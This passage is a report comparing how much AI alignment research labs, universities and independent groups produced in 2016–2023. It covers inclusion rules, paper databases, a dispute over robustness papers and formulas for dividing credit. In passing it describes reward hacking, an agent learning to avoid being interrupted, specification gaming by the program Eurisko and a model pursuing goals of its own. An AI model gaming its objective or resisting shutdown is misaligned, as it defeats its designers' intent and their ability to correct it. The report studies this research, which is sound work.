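# Comparing alignment research inside AI labs with independent and academic work, 2016–2023

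## The institutions and the research being compared

AI alignment research is technical and theoretical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, especially as the systems become more capable. It is needed because developers do not write out a machine learning system's behaviour line by line. They choose a numerical objective and some training data, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well, which may differ from what anyone wanted. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016), Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman described the aim as "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do". Writers at that time more often used the term "AI safety", a looser phrase that some also use to cover privacy, security and misuse.

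Between 2016 and 2023, people did alignment research in three settings. Labs are companies that train leading AI models, and the ones compared here are OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain (which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023) and Anthropic. Academic groups are made up of university staff and students, and include the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Independent groups and researchers are non-profits, small companies, volunteer collectives and individuals outside the labs and universities, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research and EleutherAI.

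### What each setting rewards

An AI lab depends on its products and its reputation, and safety research can help both. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), Google's announcement of its best-known early safety paper, presented the work as part of being "a responsible steward" of a new technology. OpenAI mentioned that some of the problems described in the same paper were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its software for training and testing agents. Safety researchers at a lab therefore have good reason to study the kind of system their employer builds and to produce results the employer can use or show. This evidence is thin, though, because announcements show how a company wanted the work to look, and managers may have chosen projects for other reasons.

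Universities reward papers that other academics recognise, and students have to earn degrees. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-serving member of FHI, gives a frank account of how these pressures affect alignment research. Nick Bostrom founded the institute partly to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures, but in the early years it only partly succeeded. It had three salaried researchers besides the director, and its members felt they had to write "academically legible" papers and sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. Hiring had to satisfy outside faculty members on the appointment panels. Later, administration became an obstacle, and an FHI administrator invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. Sandberg warns that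 his history is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI was also unusual as an AI group inside a philosophy faculty, and a machine-learning student can more easily justify a thesis on alignment in a computer science department.

Independent groups answer to donors and to a mission. When the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI, it explained that it had done market research on the name and that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded too narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013). Its mission was still to ensure that "smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". A group like this can spend years on a question that doesn't interest journal editors or customers. It also has fewer outsiders who can insist that it finish the work or write up the result.

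Donors shaped academic alignment research as well as independent work, so the two categories overlap. By mid-2022, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given more than $14.7 million to MIRI, an independent non-profit, and more than $17.1 million to CHAI, a university centre, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Sandberg records that it was also FHI's most important funder. Partnership on AI's *Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)* lists the Berkeley centre under "Non-Profit". OpenAI is harder to classify. In June 2016, eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) correctly described it as a nonprofit. This report counts it as a lab for the whole period because it trained AI models at or near the frontier, regardless of its legal form.

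### Who existed when

MIRI and FHI were founded long before 2016, but their founding dates are misleading. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent several years mainly explaining the problem to the public and to intellectuals. It took its present name in January 2013, after selling its annual conference and handing its rationality training to a sister organisation. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research, so MIRI had been a research group for about three years by 2016.

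FHI has a similar history. It opened at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and its early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major focus only after 2010, when a chapter on the subject in a book Bostrom was writing grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg dates the first two technical safety hires, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, to 2011 and 2012. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, lead researchers and junior staff left, and Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. One of the two main academic groups was therefore shrinking during the years when the labs' models improved fastest.

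DeepMind was a new company when its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, and OpenAI started in December 2015. Their safety work became visible in mid-2016, and the papers from that June are a firmer marker than any date for when a team formed. One, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of FHI, was about "safely interruptible" agents, and how people can stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Newspapers called it a kill switch. *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, dated 29 August 2016, announced CHAI. CHAI's founders said they aimed to redirect the whole field towards "provably beneficial systems".

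In 2021, Anthropic started as a company in San Francisco, and Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, started as non-profits. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, had formed in 2020. Any total for 2016–2023 therefore covers eight years of work at DeepMind but at most three at Anthropic or Redwood, so a fair comparison has to go year by year or adjust for the number of years each group was active.

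### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Google and OpenAI announced in June 2016, is the best single illustration of how hard it is to separate the three settings. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out to turn a speculative debate about dangerous AI into a list of experiments that machine-learning researchers could start at once. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and sorted them by where in the design process something goes wrong. They used a fictional office-cleaning robot for their examples.

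The designer may have written down the wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box, it will knock over a vase in its way, because the objective does not mention vases. This problem is called negative side effects. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, which is called reward hacking. Alternatively, the designer may know what is wanted but be unable to check often enough. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but it cannot ask the office staff about every object, so it needs scalable oversight. The remaining two problems arise in learning, even with a correct objective. Safe exploration means that the robot may experiment with ways of mopping but must never try a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those of training, such as a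 factory floor where habits learned in an office are dangerous.

The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives a fair idea of the paper's level of detail. An obvious remedy is to penalise change, for example by subtracting from the reward some measure of distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state $s_i$ and the initial state $s_0$. But this gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including those caused by nature or other people. A better penalty compares the future under the agent's actions with the future under a passive policy, $\pi_{null}$, in which the agent does nothing. This penalises only the changes for which the agent is responsible, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box isn't really passive. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers several such partial solutions, describes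 the flaw in each, and suggests experiments.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is hard to classify by institution. Its title page lists Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Four of the six authors, including the lead authors, worked at labs, so it counts as lab research whether papers are classified by the majority of their authors or by their lead authors. If institutions are classified by legal form, OpenAI counts as a non-profit, and the paper comes from a company, a non-profit and two universities. The acknowledgements further complicate Christiano's affiliation, because he had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and did a minority of his work at OpenAI and as a contractor for Theiss Research.

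The paper's ideas also came from several places. Amodei and colleagues noted that Armstrong had informally discussed a version of the side-effects problem in 2012, and they pointed to work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others at Berkeley as one way to attack it. They credited informal writing by two of the coauthors, including Christiano's blog, as inspiration for parts of the text. They thanked Shane Legg of DeepMind, Toby Ord of FHI and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, among others, for comments. Some of the coauthors also had close ties to a funder, Open Philanthropy. In a post on its blog, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) described four of them as friends and technical advisors of the foundation.

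Contemporary readers simplified this history in the labs' favor. *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (Krakovna, 2016) credited Google in its headline but named OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford in its first sentence. eWeek did much the same. Neither was wrong, since OpenAI itself said that Google Brain researchers had led the work, but anyone who reconstructs the history from headlines will give the labs too much credit.

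The authors distinguished their work from that of others by method. They described FHI and MIRI as part of a "futurist community" whose studies had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning, with MIRI's at "a more philosophical level", and they presented their own programme as empirical. Steinhardt and Christiano, both at universities, shared this empirical approach with their colleagues at Google. The contrast between empirical and philosophical work is therefore easily mistaken for one between labs and everyone else.

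People from different settings had also worked together before 2016. MIRI (2013) reported on a November 2012 workshop on logic and probability with four participants: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Christiano of Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. Individual researchers also had ties to different settings over their careers. AI Watch, a volunteer database of people and organisations in the field, connects Christiano with ten organisations, including OpenAI, Berkeley, FHI and MIRI, though it rarely records what kind of position someone held, and some of these connections may not have been jobs.

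### Three questions

People who compare the settings may be asking which produced more research, whose research others used more, or whether the setting itself caused any differences. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books, according to Sandberg, who adds that a fair amount of this may have served to fulfil grants. The total is impressive for so small a group, but it reflects what funders and faculty rewarded at least as much as what the institute thought important, and it doesn't show which papers anyone built on.

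An institution that produces few papers can still produce widely used ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counts as one paper, the same as a paper that nobody read, yet *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still described it eight years later as "a commonly cited taxonomy". Wide use does not show that a paper is right. *Revisited* matched three of the original five problems to real cases and looked for aspects of each case that existing frameworks did not adequately address, so its citation of the earlier paper is both a sign of influence and a criticism.

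Judging whether the setting made the difference requires knowing what the same people would have done elsewhere, which nobody observed. If labs led on both production and use, it might have been because they gave researchers better models and more computing power, because they hired people who would have done equally good work at a university, or because readers pay more attention to a paper with Google's name on it. The evidence for *Concrete Problems* is mixed. *Concrete Problems* thanks Google Brain for a supportive environment and for encouraging publication, so the lab plausibly helped. But some of the thinking was already on Christiano's blog, and part of the money came from a non-profit. A comparison should estimate the counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, group or institution, and counts of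 papers or citations don't measure it.

Output and citation counts can also understate a grant's effect. A small grant that lets one person spend a year on alignment, instead of leaving for unrelated work, may yield a single paper with few readers. That grant adds little to either count, although the paper would not exist without it.

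## Deciding which research to count

Measuring how much alignment research the labs, universities and independent groups produced requires a rule for which papers count. People compiling these counts have used three kinds of rule. Counting by motive includes a paper if its authors wrote it because they were concerned about advanced AI. Counting by topic includes a paper if it deals with a listed subject, such as interpretability or reward hacking, whatever the authors' reasons. Counting by usefulness includes a paper if it helps to solve the alignment problem, even if its authors didn't know about the problem.

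A paper on getting an image classifier to cope with blurred photographs counts as alignment research by topic, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed robustness to unfamiliar conditions among its five problems. It doesn't count by motive if a doctoral student wrote it to improve medical scanners. Its usefulness depends on whether the method still works on much more capable systems, which nobody could have known at the time.

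The choice of rule also favours some settings over others. Counting by motive favours organisations with a declared safety mission, because a compiler can often guess the motive from the organisation's name on the paper. Counting by topic favours universities, where many more people study robustness for ordinary scientific or commercial reasons. Counting by usefulness favours whichever approach the judge expects to work, and experimental and theoretical researchers disagreed about which would.

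### How far the totals diverge

In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published a bibliographic database, partly to help donors assess the organisations they might fund. They counted a paper if it contributed something of substance and was directly motivated by concern about the safety of transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change society as much as industrialisation did). They left out any paper that somebody would probably have written without that concern. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because some researchers worked in places where the subject would have seemed too strange. Peer review was not required either, so preprints, theses and book chapters all counted.

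The database's compilers searched mainly by institution. They listed 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety, including CHAI, FHI, MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, asked them for papers the database lacked, and looked through review articles. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of formally written research from these organisations since 2016. That part of the database held about 360 items, some of them on forecasting and governance. It had 73 technical papers from 2019, and the rest of the database had another 19. The compilers found outside papers haphazardly, so those 19 are probably a small sample of what existed. Google Brain was not among the 17 organisations, so its papers were included in the well-covered part only if a listed organisation had also employed an author or supported the work.

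*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counts papers by topic, and only at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified each paper as safety, meaning work on misaligned or dangerous frontier systems, or as a neighbouring category such as reliability, fairness or general capabilities. It put nine papers from 2019 under safety. The method misses everything the conferences did not accept, including workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. The paper acknowledges that this is a large part of safety work, and recommends reading its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning.

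Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also counts by topic, but far more broadly. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, an average of 7,500 a year. The figure for 2019 must be lower than that average, because annual output roughly quadrupled over the period. *How we define AI safety tools* defines the field as research that tries to make sure AI systems do their intended job in real use and cause little harm. This includes work on alignment with human intentions, biased training data, explainability, the testing of deployed systems and the training of users. *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier edition covering 2017 to 2022, identified prominent clusters of papers on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, among other topics.

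ETO had too many articles to read, so it trained a classifier. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these, and the two groups agreed on 75%, according to ETO's *Documentation*. The staff then wrote 83 rough rules, most of which matched words, venues or dates, used them to label thousands more articles, and trained the classifier on those labels. In a test against the human labels, 73.1% of the articles the classifier flagged were relevant to safety, and it flagged 79.8% of all the relevant articles.

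The classifier's false positives and missed articles partly cancel out. If it did as well on the whole collection as it did in the test, about 32,900 of the 45,000 articles are about safety, which is 79.8% of a true total of about 41,000. That assumption is generous because ETO's staff chose their test sample from articles that already looked relevant. Safety makes up only about 2% of AI research, and false positives usually form a larger share of the results when the target is rare. Still, classifier errors could not plausibly explain the gap between thousands of articles a year and 92. Most of the gap comes from how broad the definition and search are.

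The annual figures from the two smaller datasets are as follows. Riedel and Deibel's first edition stopped at 2020.

| Year | Riedel and Deibel: technical papers, 17 organisations | Riedel and Deibel: technical papers, all organisations | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*: safety papers | Papers accepted at the three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 73 | 92 | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 50 | 82 | 26 | 3,669 |
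| 2021 | – | – | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | – | – | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | – | – | 101 | 6,619 |

Whether the field appears to have grown between 2019 and 2020 depends on the dataset. The conference count nearly tripled, while Riedel and Deibel's count for the 17 organisations fell by almost a third. They could not explain the fall. The pandemic or delays in adding recent papers to organisations' publication lists may have contributed, but neither explains why the number of papers on governance and strategy did not fall as well. When they included blog posts and other web content, the total rose from 125 items to 161.

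The counts for 2019, 9 and 73, probably differ more because the compilers searched different sources than because they defined safety differently, since most kinds of document in Riedel and Deibel's database could never have appeared at the three conferences. But the definitions must have mattered too. Those conferences accepted many papers on robustness in 2019, and the language model classified only nine papers as safety, so it must have put nearly all the robustness papers in other categories.

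*Concrete Problems* shows how much an inclusion rule can miss. It easily meets Riedel and Deibel's criteria. It was published too early for either of the other datasets, but a later date would not have helped. It was a preprint, not a paper at one of the three conferences, and ETO's written definition ordinarily excludes research agendas and is less likely to admit papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for others. The same definition would exclude a good deal of the work of MIRI and other groups that spent much of their effort defining the problem. ETO's total for 2019 is about five hundred times Riedel and Deibel's, but its definition excludes some kinds of work that theirs includes.

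Other counts also depend heavily on which topics are included. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counted 992 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2023, nearly ten times the 101 safety papers in the table, though it used a different set of conferences. The search for *AI safety* (2020), a survey of publications from 1985 to 2019, covered value alignment, reward hacking and interruptibility alongside AI ethics, policy, fairness and privacy. A search that broad can produce a high count for a university department that does no alignment research.

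Two studies with similar definitions produced similar results. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports 0.7% and 6.1% for the same years. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of Silva's papers and both studies relied on a language model's reading of abstracts. Silva describes the choice of definitions given to the models as the main design decision, and uses a narrow definition in order to criticise it. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and Silva argues that a field that excludes discrimination from "safety" has already decided whose harm counts. A narrow definition suits a comparison of alignment research,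 but because it covers only one set of problems, it can't show which setting did most to make AI safe in a wider sense.

### The dispute over two robustness papers

In a comment on Riedel and Deibel's announcement, Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, said their list leaned towards well-known organisations. He compared two papers from the same year, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author. One introduced AugMix, which makes image classifiers more robust by training them on blends of altered copies of each picture. The other, on "common corruptions", set a standard test of how well classifiers handle noise, blur and similar damage. The database included the AugMix paper but omitted the corruptions paper, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

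He thought the bias hurt junior doctoral students most, and said Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan would rank at or near the top in most years if the compilers counted all their safety-relevant work. He admitted he wasn't neutral, having worked with them, but he made the same complaint about Zico Kolter's group, which he had less reason to favour. Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen had worked there on verification, mathematically proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. The database omitted their papers but included DeepMind's work on nearly identical questions, some of it built directly on Wong's.

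Riedel accepted part of the charge, agreeing that the database was biased towards safety organisations but not towards large ones, since small organisations were better at answering the compilers' emails. The compilers had no practical way to track individuals outside those organisations, which Riedel conceded was unfair. Riedel disagreed with Steinhardt about the two Hendrycks papers, however, and considered both borderline. On reflection, Riedel would have left them out, because someone would probably have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. Riedel added the missing papers for the time being but expected a later review to remove them.

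Steinhardt answered that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail the same test. He also imagined MIRI researchers working on verification without attracting much interest from academics. He thought their papers would be included because they came from MIRI, while papers by Wong, Kolter, Raghunathan and their colleagues, who had made enough progress on verification for many others to follow, would be left out. Such a rule rewards researchers for failing to interest anyone else. Riedel replied that the MIRI researchers would probably have explained the connection to transformative AI, so that a non-specialist could see it, and that consistency would mean dropping the doubtful lab papers too. Steinhardt said he would worry less about young researchers if the compilers held DeepMind and CHAI to the same standard.

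Riedel also explained that "motivation" in the criteria meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, not whether authors were altruistic. Applying that rule is close to judging usefulness, which takes expertise. Riedel was running the database as a side project and could not tell from the abstracts that the verification papers were notable. Hendrycks, who had the expertise, took a broader view. He listed both papers as safety work, under the heading of robustness, in his answer to *What are good alignment conference papers?* (2021), a question on the Alignment Forum, a moderated website for alignment research.

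This could happen even if the compilers did not favour DeepMind, because affiliation affected both which papers they were likely to see and their guess about why someone had written a borderline paper. The same problem affects the totals. In the 2019 figures, 73 of 92 technical papers (79%) came from the 17 listed organisations. The compilers had searched them far more thoroughly than anywhere else, so 79% is not a reliable estimate of those organisations' share of the work.

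The surest remedy is to judge papers without knowing who wrote them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so having DeepMind co-authors could not have helped AugMix. Compilers can also look for motive in the text. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers, excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. Anyone can check whether a paper meets that rule without knowing who wrote it, but the rule excludes work by the researchers Riedel and Deibel wanted to protect, who cared about alignment and thought it wiser not to mention it.

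Searching by citation has its own bias. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) began with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used an AI model to read roughly 3,000 that looked relevant. The resulting database of nearly 4,000 papers leans towards the topics of the original 350. It initially contained nothing from Distill, an online journal that published important interpretability research by people at labs, because the search depended on preprints and their citations. Other searches cover only one side of the comparison. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers from three companies, partly by going through the companies' own websites. No university maintains an equivalent page for alignment, so any difference between those 80 papers and the results of a keyword search of academic journals could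 reflect the search methods as much as where the research was done.

### Research that never aimed at alignment

Riedel's test excludes work that would have happened anyway. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that such work matters a great deal. Leech, who declared being a doctoral student as a conflict of interest, was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them favoured AI safety because so few people worked on it, but Leech thought they had undercounted. If even a small fraction of academic AI research helped with alignment by accident, that help could equal the contribution of all the deliberate work.

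He divided the field by motive rather than by employer. His "EA safety" category covered FHI, MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. It included work done at universities, which made up perhaps a third of the category. His "academic contribution" therefore leaves out FHI and CHAI, the best-known academic alignment groups. It covers only what universities contributed unintentionally, so a full academic total would also have to include their deliberate work.

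The argument relies on what Leech called the mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some work on current systems will carry over to far more advanced ones. He defined four quantities. $C$ is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, meaning what systems can do. $S$ is the share that goes into short-term safety, such as making present systems reliable. $CS$ is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and $SL$ is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. ($CS$ and $SL$ are single quantities, not products.) The share of all AI research that is relevant to long-term safety is then

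$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

The left-hand term applies both overlaps to capabilities research, and the right-hand term applies one to short-term safety research. Leech very roughly estimated the number of academics working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists. Multiplying $SR$ by this number gives the equivalent number of people doing relevant work.

Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Suppose that 90% of research is on capabilities and 2% on short-term safety, that 5% of the capabilities work helps with short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety work helps in the long term. Then

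$$SR = (0.90 \times 0.05 \times 0.10) + (0.02 \times 0.10) = 0.0045 + 0.0020 = 0.0065$$

In a field of 90,000 people, that is equivalent to 585 researchers. Leech assumed that adjacent work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, a discount he deliberately set very high. That leaves the equivalent of 117 researchers. For comparison, he cited an annual literature review that covered about 110 researchers who had published on AI safety in 2019, most of them in or near EA safety. On these made-up figures, academics who weren't trying to solve alignment would have contributed about as much as the researchers who were.

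The result is fragile. Nearly 70% of the 585 comes from capabilities research, done by people who would not describe themselves as working on safety. Both terms also contain $SL$, the share of short-term safety work that helps in the long term. If that share is 1% instead of 10%, the discounted total falls from 117 to about 12, and if it is zero, so is the total. Leech acknowledged this, and he was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in any particular estimate of it. He left out some things that favour academia, including its supply of senior researchers who can train students and its access to government money.

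Buck Shlegeris, who later helped to found Redwood Research, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought that alignment probably needs people who concentrate on it, and that researchers trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He suggested comparing what each side had contributed instead of estimating a discount directly. He thought EA safety had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implied a discount well above 80%. Using the invented figures, if 110 targeted researchers produced 70% of the value and the equivalent of 585 others produced 30%, each of the others would be worth about 8% of a targeted researcher, a discount of 92%.

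Shlegeris also argued that Leech's own evidence did not suggest parity between academic and EA safety work. As a check on the model, Leech had listed academic work with implications for alignment, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Shlegeris counted nine items from two decades. Leech had then named two pieces of EA safety work from 2019 alone that he considered more significant, one of them on the danger that a trained model might pursue goals of its own.

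Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he happened to know about, and that if someone with his shallow knowledge of AI could think of nine, there were probably many more. He agreed that weighting by value was clearly better than counting people, which he had done because it was easy, and he asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment he could use instead. Another point of disagreement, he said, was how well general skill in AI research transfers to alignment. After reading all the responses, he concluded that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

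That is a fair verdict on the argument, but comparing lab research with independent and academic work requires the numbers. Shlegeris's 70% was also an impression, from someone on the targeted side, and other readers were less sure. A commenter signing as Vojta thought that working on a relevant topic without knowing about the larger risk might make research 10% less useful, or 98% less. Applied to the invented figures, those discounts give 527 researchers and 12. Another commenter objected that much academic work speeds up capabilities at least as much as safety, in which case its net contribution could be smaller than any discount on its benefits would suggest.

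Some research has contributed to alignment by accident. *Unintentional AI safety research* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that won a national championship in a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. Lenat was studying how programs could discover rules of thumb, but Eurisko was also an early demonstration of what alignment researchers now call specification gaming, or satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. People recognised its value for alignment only after they had a name for the problem. Anyone who counts research by its usefulness therefore has to keep revising the list, and a list made in 2023 will undercount work whose value is recognised later.

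### Growth outside the dedicated organisations

Leech also predicted that academia would do more safety research over time and might eventually dwarf the EA contribution. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* allows a partial check using conference data. It searched the full text of each safety paper for mentions of listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to confirm each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had backing from at least one of these. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. The number of backed papers rose thirtyfold, while the number without such backing rose from 4 to 804.

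The nine papers from 2019 are too few to support a percentage, since reclassifying one would change that year's figure by 11 points. The total across all years is more reliable. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had backing, including roughly a third of those from before 2026 and about a sixth of those from 2026. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The list of organisations may distort the results more, because any organisation missing from it counts as outside the field, and new organisations are the easiest to miss.

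The decline in this share means that a larger proportion of safety papers came from people with no visible connection to the institutions or donors that had built the field. It doesn't mean that universities overtook labs, because the list includes Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, as well as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a university group with a grant from Open Philanthropy counts as backed.

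The three conferences accepted 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023 and 2,113 from 2024 to 2026, even though the NeurIPS papers for 2026 were still to come. For the period when Leech and Shlegeris were arguing, the conference record contains only a few dozen papers, far too few to show which of them was right. The later growth can't settle the question either without some measure of quality. The compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to extreme risks, but they found language models poor at the task and thought that even human judges might disagree. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* concluded that most of the papers were not substantive and blamed an academic system that rewards novelty and citations. Its author had only recently come to the field, and a compiler who shared his opinion would discard most of the database before making any comparison.

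## Counting papers and dividing credit between institutions

After choosing which papers to include, the compiler of a dataset has to decide which institutions to credit for each one. This is easy when a paper has one author with one employer, but much alignment research had authors at several institutions, and the compilers of the main datasets credited those institutions in different ways.

The most generous rule gives one whole paper to every institution with an author on it. The first-author rule gives the paper only to the first-named author's institution, because in machine learning that author has usually done most of the work. The lead-institution rule gives it to whichever institution the compiler judges to have led the project. Compilers can also split the paper equally among the institutions, regardless of how many authors each had, or equally among the authors, with each author's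 share going to their institution.

With author shares, institution $k$ gets the following fraction of a paper $p$ that has $n_p$ authors:

$$s_{k,p} = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p} a_{i,k}$$

Here $a_{i,k}$ is the fraction of author $i$'s affiliation assigned to institution $k$. It is 1 for an author who works only there, 0 for an author who works elsewhere, and ½ for someone who lists two institutions, if the compiler splits the affiliation evenly. Adding up the shares $s_{k,p}$ over all papers gives institution $k$'s total. Each author's fractions add up to one, so the shares of each paper do too, and the totals for all institutions add up to the number of papers. Under the any-affiliation rule, the totals can add up to more than the number of papers, because a paper from three institutions is counted three times.

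### One paper under every rule

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents with a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The paper has six authors. On the title page of the conference version, Christiano and colleagues gave OpenAI as the affiliation of Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, DeepMind as that of Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, and Google Brain as that of Tom Brown. Taking those affiliations at face value, the rules give these results:

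| Rule | OpenAI | DeepMind | Google Brain | Leading institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 | OpenAI |
| Lead institution, judged by first and last authors | 1 | 0 | 0 | OpenAI |
| Lead institution, judged by number of authors | 0 | 1 | 0 | DeepMind |
| Equal shares per institution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Three-way tie |
| Shares per author | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | DeepMind |

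According to a footnote to his name, Brown did the work while at OpenAI. Counting him there changes the result again. OpenAI and DeepMind then have three authors each and tie with author shares of 0.50, and Google Brain drops out. For a comparison of research settings, the footnote is a better guide than his affiliation at publication because it records where he did the work. A compiler who collects affiliations automatically will probably miss the footnote.

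The preprint gives no affiliation for Brown. A compiler working from that version could leave a sixth of the paper unassigned, or could treat Brown as an independent researcher and credit that sixth to people outside the labs. Someone who uses today's company names would combine Google Brain with DeepMind and, going by the conference title page, credit Google DeepMind with 0.67 of the paper and OpenAI with 0.33.

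For a paper written jointly by OpenAI and DeepMind, the rule for dividing credit matters a great deal when comparing those two labs but hardly at all when comparing labs with universities, because nearly every rule gives all the credit to labs. The rule does affect the second comparison when a paper has authors at both labs and universities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had three authors at Google Brain and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The universities get no credit if it all goes to the first author's institution, a third if it is divided equally among the authors, and half if it is divided equally among the four institutions.

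### Which rule to use

Abramo and D'Angelo (2018) studied this problem in the life sciences, where the order of names indicates who contributed most. Using papers from 2004 to 2008, they measured how much ignoring the number of co-authors or their order distorted productivity rankings of Italian universities, and they recommended against indicators that ignore either. Their advice counts against both the any-affiliation rule and plain author shares, which give the person who had the idea the same credit as someone who only cleaned up the code.

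*Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (Egghe and Rousseau, 2025) describes full credit for every author and a $1/N$ share for each of $N$ authors as two extremes of a continuum. One intermediate rule takes the square root of each institution's share. Applied to the conference title page of the 2017 paper, it gives DeepMind 0.71, OpenAI 0.58 and Google Brain 0.41. The sum is 1.69, compared with 1 for author shares and 3 for full credit. No fact about the paper makes the square root more correct than some other root, so a compiler who picks one is deciding how much to reward collaboration.

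Author shares are the best default for comparing settings. They add up to the number of papers, they require no judgement about who led the work, and an institution can't raise its total much by putting one person on many papers. The any-affiliation count is still worth reporting beside them because it measures how many projects an institution's staff took part in. If the settings rank differently under the two counts, neither ranking deserves much confidence.

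### Totals for 2016 to 2020

Riedel and Deibel's database covers the first five years of the period. They divided credit for each paper equally among the organisations associated with it, counting only the 17 on their list: two labs (DeepMind and OpenAI), six university centres and nine independent groups. They associated a paper with an organisation if an author gave it as an affiliation or if the paper acknowledged funding from it. They also made a few corrections after writing to the organisations.

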